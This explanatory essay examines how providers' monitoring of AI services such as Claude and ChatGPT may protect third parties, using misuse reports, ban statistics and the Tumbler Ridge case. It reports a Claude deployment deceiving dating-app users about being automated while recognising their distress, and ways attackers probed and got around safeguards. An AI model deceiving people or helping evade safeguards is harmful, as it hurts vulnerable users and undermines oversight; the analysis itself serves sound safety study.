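# Spillover safety benefits of monitoring and accountability for widely used AI services

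## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A company that runs an AI system for many customers can usually see what they do with it and can refuse to serve some of them. This oversight protects the company and, ideally, its customers. It may also protect people who have never used the system. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave this possible benefit as one of five reasons to work on accountability in machine learning. He had in mind services far more powerful than those available at the time, but a recent and much smaller case of fraud illustrates most of the claim.

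### A fraud case and the basic terms

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a fraud network in Cambodia, very probably operating from the border town of Poipet. According to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement, members used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to their targets, write promotional material and do office chores such as internal notices. They used false identities to win people's trust and then steer them into sham investments in cryptocurrency or gold. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the network also ran fake police scams. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies in the industry. It did not know how much money the network had taken, though some of the fraudsters had mentioned in their chats that victims lost thousands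 of dollars.

ChatGPT is an *AI service*, an AI system that a company runs and that many users or programs reach over a network. OpenAI is the *provider*, the company that runs the service and can see and limit its use. The fraudsters were users. Someone who answered a friendly message and later sent money was a *third party*, a person or organisation that an AI service affects without their using or providing it. That person may also have had a ChatGPT account, but the account played no part in the harm and gave no protection against it.

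Economists would call the victim's loss an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The fraudsters paid OpenAI the same amount whether their messages cost a stranger nothing or several thousand dollars. Externalities can also be favourable. If the bans stopped a fraud in progress, its target benefited without paying OpenAI for the protection, and probably without ever hearing of it. A *spillover benefit* is a gain in safety for third parties that results from oversight of a service they do not use. It is hard to measure because it consists of losses that did not happen. In the Poipet case, OpenAI could not put a figure even on the losses that victims had suffered.

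*Monitoring* means collecting and reviewing information about how people use a deployed AI system and what the system does. OpenAI's review found a group of coordinated accounts with a consistent pattern of fraud, and some content about human trafficking and forced criminal work. But IT之家 reports that the first lead came from WhatsApp, so the case is weaker evidence for OpenAI's own detection than if OpenAI had found the accounts unaided. Monitors also produce *false positives*, which are harmless activities flagged as harmful, such as a novelist drafting a con man's letters or a charity translating scam messages to warn people about them.

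*Accountability* differs from monitoring and is more demanding. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, divides the relationship into much the same steps. Scholars had disagreed over whether possible consequences belong in the definition. Bovens included them because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still be very effective at securing redress.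 The consequences may also come from somebody other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

By that standard, the Poipet case, as the press reported it, involved much monitoring but little accountability. The fraudsters lost their accounts, but nobody asked them to explain their conduct. OpenAI described its own conduct to the public, apparently by choice. Bovens does not count this as accountability, because he considers transparency only a precondition until a particular forum has the standing to ask questions. The relationship of users to the provider therefore needs to be considered separately from that of the provider to an outside body.

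### Critch's argument

Critch was writing about what he calls existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks as morally grave as human extinction. He scored ten areas of research by how much a contribution to each might help. He gave eight out of ten to accountability in machine learning, which he describes as making it easier to hold people or institutions accountable for the effects of machine learning systems. Only interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, scored as high. He called the scores entirely subjective. He also gave accountability just three out of ten for educational value because, he said, technical work in the area was still highly undeveloped.

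The high score makes more sense given his general view of what technical research is for. Governments and the public make demands on technology companies, such as that AI be fair, and a company can dismiss these demands as technically impossible. It loses that excuse once researchers publish a working method. Critch argues that the excuse is much easier to maintain if the method is ten years away instead of one. On this view, accountability research can do good by making a rule practicable, apart from any monitoring tool it produces.

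The first four of his five points concern technology companies more than their products. Critch wrote that companies are black boxes to the rest of society because they can build almost any algorithm in a private laboratory, including some that could do serious harm. He argued that society should therefore become less permissive with them, as it already is with drug companies, which need certification before making synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety protocols, and undergo third-party audits. Machine-learning systems are also black boxes, even to their creators, and this had made some researchers uncomfortable enough to start holding conferences on accountability. In his fourth point, Critch hoped that this discomfort would spread. If more researchers worked on accountability, employees and regulators might ask whether developers should answer to the public, and executives to governments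 and civic society.

The fifth point does not depend on the hope that researchers will extend their unease about opaque products to opaque companies. Critch argued that accountability would still be useful in a future where transformative AI (AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did) provides services to many agents simultaneously. "Agents" here can cover people, firms and programs. Progress on defining and monitoring accountability could then "infuse" those services with more accountability, "and hence safety to the rest of the world".

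He argued that individual actors in such an economy should not develop highly potent technologies in private unless they follow safety procedures that have public legitimacy and that outsiders can audit. He also argued that systems for reviewing and updating accountability arrangements could find and correct harmful behaviour among many interacting agents, including dangers to human survival that arise from a distributed system as a whole, such as extreme consumption of resources and pollution.

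These would protect outsiders in different ways. An audit duty applies to people who build something dangerous, ideally before it can hurt anyone, whereas detection happens while the services are running. Only detection resembles the Poipet case. The audit duty could still take effect through a shared service if a developer did its work there, but nobody else monitors a company that experiments on its own computers.

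Critch did not explain how either part leads from accountability to safety. The passage is a few sentences long, gives no worked example, and relies almost entirely on the word "hence" to connect the two. Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano and others disputed various parts of the post in its comments, but the discussion did not supply the missing steps. Monitoring that nobody acts on would make a service more transparent without making anyone safer, and so would a ban that sends the banned user to another service.

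### The services model behind the argument

The setting for the fifth point comes from *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler started from services that companies already offered, such as translation, speech recognition, image recognition and search, whereas much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expected such services to multiply until together they could perform any task, including developing new services, and he called the result comprehensive AI services. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, with limited supervision. In Drexler's picture, agents would be one kind of product among many.

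The new picture shifts attention from what machines might choose to do to what people might do with them. Drexler accepted that advanced services could "empower bad actors", and that a service to one person may be a threat to another. He thought the same technology could help to detect and defend against such people, but left the methods for later study.

Drexler's passages on pooled experience explain why a widely used service might be a good place for oversight. People learn mostly from their own lives, but a provider can gather the experience of every copy of a system and use it to improve them all. Drexler gave the example of Tesla, which was then building roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and feeding their combined experience into a central development process. With N copies at work, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long as it would with one copy,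 and each copy's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N.

Something similar holds for errors. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. If the provider notices the first incident of a new kind in any copy and promptly repairs all N copies, only one copy ever makes that error, and the chance that it will be any particular copy is at most 1/N. Drexler applied this conclusion to the burden on users and supervisors, but it also applies to bystanders such as pedestrians, since a fleet of a million vehicles makes the mistake once when it might have made it a million times. It applies less well to misuse, because the bound assumes that somebody notices the problem and that the repair holds, and a fraudster looks for a way around the repair.

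Drexler also proposed having AI systems monitor others of comparable ability by examining their plans and actions, warning of problems, and intervening where necessary. He distinguished monitoring from two other roles that people can play in AI research. Participants work inside the process and may slow it down, and guides set its objectives, while monitors observe from outside to prompt intervention. Monitoring of this kind need not slow the research. However, he made this argument about basic research and expressly excluded applications that directly affect the world. A provider that wants to stop a harmful message before it is sent may well have to make monitoring part of the process and accept some delay.

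The other half of the setting is that many parties are involved. Five months before Critch's post, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classified delegation to AI by the number of human parties and AI systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person or well-organised institution relies on one AI system, while in "multi/multi" delegation, many people or institutions rely on many systems. Accountability was the only one of Critch's ten research areas that he classified as multi/multi.

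Critch and Krueger expected that soon after anyone built a powerful AI system that served its owner well, there would be many such systems and many parties with a stake in them. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree over how to use the system. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups would have reason to reproduce what they had seen. Oversight then becomes harder, because the party that wants to understand a system often doesn't own it. Critch and Krueger ask how one party can examine another's system while respecting the owner's privacy, and how to use a limited number of inspections to answer the questions that matter most.

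One of Critch and Krueger's research directions comes close to the audit half of the fifth point. Researchers would work out what resources a group needs to build a dangerously powerful system, and regulators would use the answer to decide who must register and accept audits. American farm rules already work this way, applying only above certain levels of production, land area or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that developers might acquire computing power just short of the threshold, much as drivers tend to travel at or near a published speed limit.

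The services of 2026 partly resemble Drexler's model. Providers run their systems centrally, serve very large numbers of people from them, and can change a system for everyone at once. Agents have become a more prominent product than he suggested. The larger difference is that each system is more general than he expected. Drexler thought broad ability would come from combining specialised components, and he doubted that training a single system was the best way to get skills as different as conversation and driving. The Poipet fraudsters got their invented identities, translations, advertising and staff notices from one service. A provider in that position can see several stages of the same fraud. But most of the requests could look ordinary on their own, because honest customers also want translations and office notices.

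The available cases also differ in scale from the threat to human survival that concerned Critch, since they mostly involve theft, intrusion and similar harms. Critch and Krueger thought that solving present-day safety problems could help with existential ones where the solutions generalise, but warned that techniques which work today and fail on more powerful systems could create "a false sense of security". Evidence from fraud can show whether the steps of the argument work at all, but not whether they would still work against a far more capable system.

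### Who might benefit

The outsiders whom oversight might protect fall into three groups, and they differ in where the harm starts.

The targets in the Poipet case are *victims of a user's misuse*. Someone meant to hurt them, or at least to rob them, and the service was a tool for doing it. That intention may show in what the user types, and the provider can act against the user's account.

*Bystanders harmed by an agent's actions* may not be anyone's target. Drexler imagines a system that has learned by trial and error to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts and can read from and write to the internet. It might take a short position, which is a bet that some price will fall, and then raise the value of the bet by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid, leaving households without electricity. The user may have asked only for a profit, so a monitor has to check what the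 agent does, because the user's instructions alone would not reveal the danger.

Another group is *a public harmed by the combined effect of many systems*. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden, steep fall in the American stock market that resulted from competing firms' use of automated trading systems. Self-driving cars could also cause this kind of harm if each drove well but together they brought a city's traffic to a halt. In such cases there may be no offending account to close, and perhaps no single provider sees enough of the pattern to recognise it. Critch's remarks on pollution and resource consumption are mainly about this group, and the Poipet bans provide almost no evidence about it.

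### The claim in five steps

For any of these groups, a spillover benefit that comes from catching harmful activity requires five things to be true.

1. **Harmful activity passes through the service.** The false identities and translated messages did so in the Poipet case. A fraud that uses no AI, or somebody else's AI, leaves nothing for the provider to find.
2. **Monitoring detects it.** The provider, or someone who tips off the provider, has to pick out the harmful activity from a mass of similar and innocent use, without too many false positives.
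3. **Someone able to act has to respond.** This is where accountability comes in. OpenAI did respond, but a provider that answers to no outside body may also decide that a case is not worth the trouble.
4. **The response reduces harm to outsiders.** Closing an account takes a tool away from a fraudster. It does not follow that the fraudster's targets lose less money.
5. **The harm does not reappear elsewhere.** *Displacement* is the movement of harmful activity from a watched service to one that is watched less or not at all. The destination may be a rival company, or an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run it without a provider watching.

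A little arithmetic shows how much depends on all five holding together. Let H be the total harm of some kind that would reach third parties without oversight. Let s be the share of H that passes through the service, m the share of that which monitoring detects, r the share of detected harm that draws a response, e the share of this last amount that the response prevents at the source, and d the share of the prevented harm that comes back by another route. The spillover benefit is then

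B = H × s × m × r × e × (1 − d).

If each of the first four shares is 80 per cent and only 20 per cent of the prevented harm returns, B is about a third of H. If all of it returns, B is zero, however good the monitoring was. These figures are invented, and the formula omits at least two things. One is the people who never attempt a fraud because they expect to be caught, which would add to the benefit. The other is the burden that false positives place on innocent users. Anyone deciding how closely to watch a service would have to weigh that burden against B.

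## How can watching a service protect people who do not use it?

A provider usually has no contact with the strangers its users might harm, so it can protect them only by changing what those users, or the programs they run, can do with the service. It may block a reply, ban an account or alter the model itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly described how it goes from usage records to one of these responses.

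### From a single exchange to an investigation

Monitoring starts with automatic classifiers, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular violations. Several can run at once while a conversation continues. They have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, without using too much computing power or interrupting harmless work.

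Services can use a simpler method to detect images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with databases of known material, so nobody has to guess at the user's intentions. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026, and attributed 12,614 of them to such matches (Anthropic, 2026).

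When a classifier flags a user who seems to be producing spam or malware, the system can immediately add instructions to the prompt that steer Claude away from helping. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. The provider does not need to know who the user is. This protects whoever would have received the malicious file, provided that the user cannot get around the safeguard by rephrasing the request.

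Some harms do not show up in any single exchange. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. The user could be a developer testing the page or the operator of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately has little evidence to distinguish the two, because the fraud consists of repeating the clicks.

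One approach is to review a user's whole account. A language model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens describing the user's intent and any effects in the world. The model then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that grades possible harms by severity and cites representative exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it suggests a violation, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

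Anthropic staff judged 96 per cent of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to assess harm, and 98 per cent complete enough. The reports on whole accounts were harder to grade because they rest on broader inferences. The method found at least one kind of misuse its designers had not listed: attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

Another system, Clio, groups conversations from many users into broad topics. It can reveal the spread of a new kind of use without anyone reading individual conversations, but it is a poor way to find the person responsible. For the worst cases, Anthropic has human investigators. They look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare the company's records with outside data on known threats, and watch the forums where hackers talk. They may warn a user or close an account, and they may share what they learn with other companies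 or the authorities.

### One change for every user

Closing an account protects the potential victims of one user, while a change to a shared model or its classifiers can protect the potential victims of every user, including fraudsters nobody has identified. A provider that runs the model centrally can make such a change without a criminal's cooperation. A fix to software that runs on people's own computers works only where someone installs it, and a criminal has no reason to install one that makes crime harder.

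One decision about a shared model can affect many people, as events in June 2026 showed. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, access to the model remained restricted for two weeks, until the company restored it worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The controls were blunt and affected honest users too. A new classifier for one kind of fraud also relies on central control of the model, but it should leave most people's use unchanged.

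A flaw in a shared safeguard affects everyone who faces it. If 1,000 people want to misuse a service, and each faces an independently built safeguard with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets them through, about ten will succeed. If they all face the same safeguard, there is a 99 per cent chance that none succeeds and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but with a shared safeguard, failures are rarer and much larger.

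Real attackers also search for flaws and reuse what they find. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's misuse report for September, describes an AI laboratory that wanted to extract Claude's private reasoning to train its own model. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but it then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The laboratory wanted to copy a product, but a fraudster could test a safeguard against fraud in much the same way.

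Once the provider notices such a flaw, it can fix it for everyone. The damage therefore depends on how many attackers know about the flaw, how much harm each does per day, and how many days pass before the repair. Monitoring mainly shortens the time before the repair.

Most providers run several models, however, and a repair may not cover all of them. Anthropic's September report describes a researcher who was studying how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of the researcher's exchanges took place on two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help. People whom a laboratory accident could have harmed were better protected than if the strongest model had been available, but the weaker models still helped the project.

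### Why most flags can be wrong

People who plan serious harm are rare, so even a very good detector can flag mostly innocent people. If a service has 100 million accounts and 1 account holder in 100,000 has such a plan, that makes 1,000 people. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it adds about 100,000 innocent accounts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 100,900 flags are then correct.

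In general, let p be the share of accounts that plan harm, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Catching more of the guilty accounts barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector found all 1,000, only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to cut wrongful flags from 1,000 per million innocent accounts to about nine. The rarity of the offence matters just as much. If 1 account in 100 were guilty, as might be true of spam on some services, about 90 per cent of the original detector's flags would be correct.

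A second stage of review makes a large difference. Suppose reviewers read each flagged account in full, confirm 90 per cent of the real cases and clear 99 per cent of the innocent ones.

| | After the detector | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases still flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Innocent accounts still flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 45% |
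| Real cases missed so far | 100 | 190 |

This improvement has several drawbacks. At 15 minutes per account, one round of review would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 people. It would also miss another 90 people who were planning harm. A person or program would have examined the private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Automatic summaries of the kind that Sumers and colleagues describe would save most of the labour but would still intrude on these people's privacy.

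The calculation also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge an innocent account that the detector has wrongly flagged than any other innocent account. But the detector and the reviewers might well both mistake a novelist drafting a con man's letters for a scammer. If their errors overlap in this way, the second review would clear fewer innocent people than the table shows.

The right response depends on how reliable the flag is. A provider might add a cautious instruction to a prompt on weak evidence, because this does little harm to an innocent user. Banning everyone on the detector's list would punish about 110 innocent people for each guilty one. Even after the second review, more than half of the bans would be wrong, so investigators would still need to examine the remaining 1,810 accounts before doing anything drastic.

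### What providers have found

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and unauthorised distillation (using Claude's outputs to train another company's model). The company chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they do not represent ordinary misuse. Several of the cases had identifiable victims outside the service.

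The clearest of these cases involves a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The operator had instructed Claude never to admit that the personas were automated, and customers bought coins in the app to pay for more messages. Real workers, about one for every three AI personas, made video calls to reassure anyone suspicious. The customers exchanged messages with Claude, but the studio held the accounts, and the customers did not know they were dealing with an AI service.

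This case shows why a provider needs to look beyond single exchanges. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companionship app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any one conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, including some in which a customer disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but kept playing its role. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

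The victims were even further from the service in the data thefts that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The thieves took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also went through a software company to reach the data of about 200 of its business customers. Someone whose card details were stolen might never have heard of the software company, let alone Claude. Anthropic closed the accounts and contacted victims, but the thieves already had much of the data, so the bans could help only people whose data they had not yet stolen.

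Users linked to Chinese police and state security used Claude to monitor dissidents and people who file official complaints. In one case, Claude refused a request, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could include coercive questioning and close surveillance. In another, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledged that its protections had worked unevenly and said it would use the cases to improve its safeguards and model training.

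In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

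Most of these users wanted help with preparation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, 560 of them, or 67.3 per cent, used AI for tasks such as writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for "lateral movement", moving from one part of a network to another after breaking in.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. The researchers instead added scores for the danger posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, because they wanted working malware to trigger an alarm even if nobody had yet identified a victim. This is sensible for a warning system, but it means the score cannot be used to estimate harm done or prevented.

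The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected the 832 accounts because the company knew enough about them to identify their techniques. These accounts may differ from the others the company banned, and may differ even more from those it never noticed.

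The number of techniques someone uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, which is the most useful finding for anyone designing a monitor. The least skilled users employed about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage operation that received the maximum score used 30, similar to many medium-risk users. It stood out because its operators had set up Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction, which a classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss. Anthropic says that it has since updated its classifiers and begun blocking activities such as ransomware development on its most capable models, so a study of 832 accounts led to a change for everyone using those models.

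OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes comparable cases. One was a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Advertisements drew Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a dating service's receptionist, and the scammers then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". Another network posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. OpenAI's estimates for both scams relied heavily on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and the company could not verify them independently.

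By contrast, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes activity that seems to have had almost no effect. The company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had produced posts against American data centres and tariffs. It rated the activity in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, because the posts stayed on one platform and most drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not give the number of accounts in either group. Some related posts attacked OpenAI itself, and a provider chooses which of its cases to publicise.

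### Disruptions are not the same as harm prevented

These reports show that people misuse popular services in ways that harm non-users, and that providers can detect some of this misuse. In the formula for the spillover benefit, this means that s, the share of harm that passes through the service, and m, the share of that harm that monitoring detects, are both above zero. The reports do not show how large either share is.

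Nobody can work out how many people bans have protected, because that would require knowing what each user would have done with the account and what they did without it. In February OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Counting refusals as successes would include this case, even though the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

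A ban can also come after the customer has the work they needed. Anthropic found that a customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Closing the account ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the system kept working because it ran on the agency's side with a local AI model.

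Undetected misuse is even harder to count. In the invented example, the detector missed 100 people out of 1,000, but a real provider sees only the flags and does not know the total. It might learn of some misses from victims, or by planting test cases in its own traffic. Outsiders know even less, although they can test whether safeguards fail. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office triggered safeguards on each of the four most used AI platforms in covert tests, but still obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack.

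### Wrongful bans and weak appeals

The harm to innocent users is somewhat easier to observe, because people who lose their accounts can complain. Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months. Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) give the figures for the two halves of 2025, and the latest figures go up to June 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
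|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason, and its totals include people who broke its commercial terms or used Claude from an unsupported country, so the figure of 11.4 million bans does not measure the danger to third parties. Some bans must also have hit fake accounts that a single operator had created in bulk, since the September report describes networks with thousands of them.

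If Anthropic was right to reverse those 42,000 bans, at least that many bans were mistakes. The true number is probably higher, since some people will not have known how to appeal or thought it worth the effort. If one in ten of all bans were wrong, the number would be about 1.1 million, but that is likely to be far too high, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal against each ban. We cannot narrow this range much from the published figures.

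Some innocent people come under suspicion for what someone else did. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole customers' API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that such activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. Cutting off the key protects the next target, but it may also interrupt the business of the company it was stolen from.

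A ban on an organisation can affect many people at once. In an unverified forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous user called alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had found their Claude accounts suspended one Monday, with no warning even to administrators. More than a day later, alpinisme added, an appeal through an online form was still unanswered. If the account is accurate, the form added to the confusion by inviting each employee to appeal individually, which made the ban look personal.

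Social media companies have had the same problem for longer, and with more public attention. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple in Portugal who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal a week later, and said they could not ask for another review. In another case, hackers seized the accounts of the head of a community group, who then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human hear appeals.

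Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for the five disputed bans the New York Times raised. Those percentages may be correct, but they do not measure how many people are wrongly banned. If "13 per cent fewer" refers to the error rate and Meta makes twice as many decisions, the number of mistakes still rises by about three-quarters. A lower error rate also does not help someone whose appeal goes to another automatic system that may repeat the mistake.

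### Privacy and self-censorship

Even users who never lose an account give up some privacy. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a commentary on Anthropic's usage policy, objects that Anthropic can see conversations with Claude and can alter Claude's outputs without telling the user. Steering replies to protect a stranger from malware is an example of altering outputs.

Anthropic protects privacy partly through technical limits. Clio reports on groups of conversations, and its summaries of individual conversations have the same access restrictions as the originals. Sumers and colleagues also consider human review of unflagged conversations impractical at this scale and a potential privacy problem. These limits reduce how much staff read, but someone still has to look at a suspicious account before deciding whether to close it.

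Stronger privacy can leave a provider unable to see serious misuse. Some services offer "zero data retention", keeping no record of the content of requests. Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists in countries where Claude is not offered had used such a service to hide its customers' activity. Anthropic now argues that providers must retain some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. But a legitimate laboratory with unpublished results or patients' records would have good reason to object.

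Some people may respond to monitoring by not asking at all. Someone who suspects that a partner has put tracking software on their phone might hesitate to ask how such software works, and a student might avoid questions about ransomware. Statistics on bans and appeals cannot include conversations that never took place, so this harm could be large or small without the provider knowing. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets people who defend computer systems continue work its safeguards might otherwise block. A professional with an employer to vouch for them can probably use it more easily than the student or the person with the phone.

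## How does what one provider learns reach anyone else?

Closing an account only stops a customer from using one company's service. The people that customer meant to harm may need more protection, which someone else may be better placed to give. A provider can share what it has found with other companies, likely victims, the police, a regulator, or a public database of incidents.

### Telling other companies and likely victims

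Companies can most easily share identifiers, such as email addresses, web domains and the fingerprints of known abuse images. The company that receives them searches its own records and closes any matching accounts. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs a scheme called Lantern for sharing signs of child sexual exploitation in this way. In its pilot, the file-storage company Mega passed on web addresses that Meta used to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This shows that one company's finding can lead to action at another, though the number of removals doesn't measure how many children were protected.

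A description of a method is harder to use. If one provider warns another about fraudsters who pose as lawyers, the recipient has to build a detector, which may also flag real lawyers. Companies also sort their cases differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no standard classification of AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare companies' judgements of severity. They also note that the signs of a single incident may be scattered among cloud hosts, partner companies and developers who build products on somebody else's model.

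Each of these companies has reasons to keep its part private. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that usage data can show competitors where to find new business. Business customers expect confidentiality, and details of misuse may teach other people how to repeat it. Sharing those details privately reduces this last risk, but then outsiders cannot check whether the sharing helped.

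Likely victims can sometimes act faster than anyone else. When Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters data thefts, the companies among them could change their passwords and look for the weakness the thieves had used. Someone in the middle of a romance scam could stop sending money if warned. But the provider may know that person only as a first name in a translated message. Even if it had a phone number, it would have to reveal something about a user's private conversations based only on a suspicion, and the person might reasonably mistake the warning for another scam.

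### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. According to the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". It decided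 that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

More of the conversations became public on 8 December 2026, when a court unsealed parts of the complaints that victims' families had filed. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports that in spring 2025 the user told ChatGPT she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack but had not acted on those thoughts. In other exchanges she said she had access to firearms, discussed several possible targets, and wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously but would not call the police.

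OpenAI's reviewers could not have read all of this before the ban. At least one exchange, about how people online would see her after a shooting, took place roughly six months before the attack, when her first account was already closed. She had opened a second one. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but that it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

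The families and the province also dispute the company's explanation of why it made no referral. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary on the court filings, summarises the province's allegation that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that OpenAI's leadership declined. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the monitoring worked and the failure came in the response, so better detection would not have helped. If the reviewers saw no imminent danger, the fault lay more in the threshold for referral or in how they applied it.

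*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The provincial government says OpenAI attended a planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the shooter's account, then asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger an automated flag.

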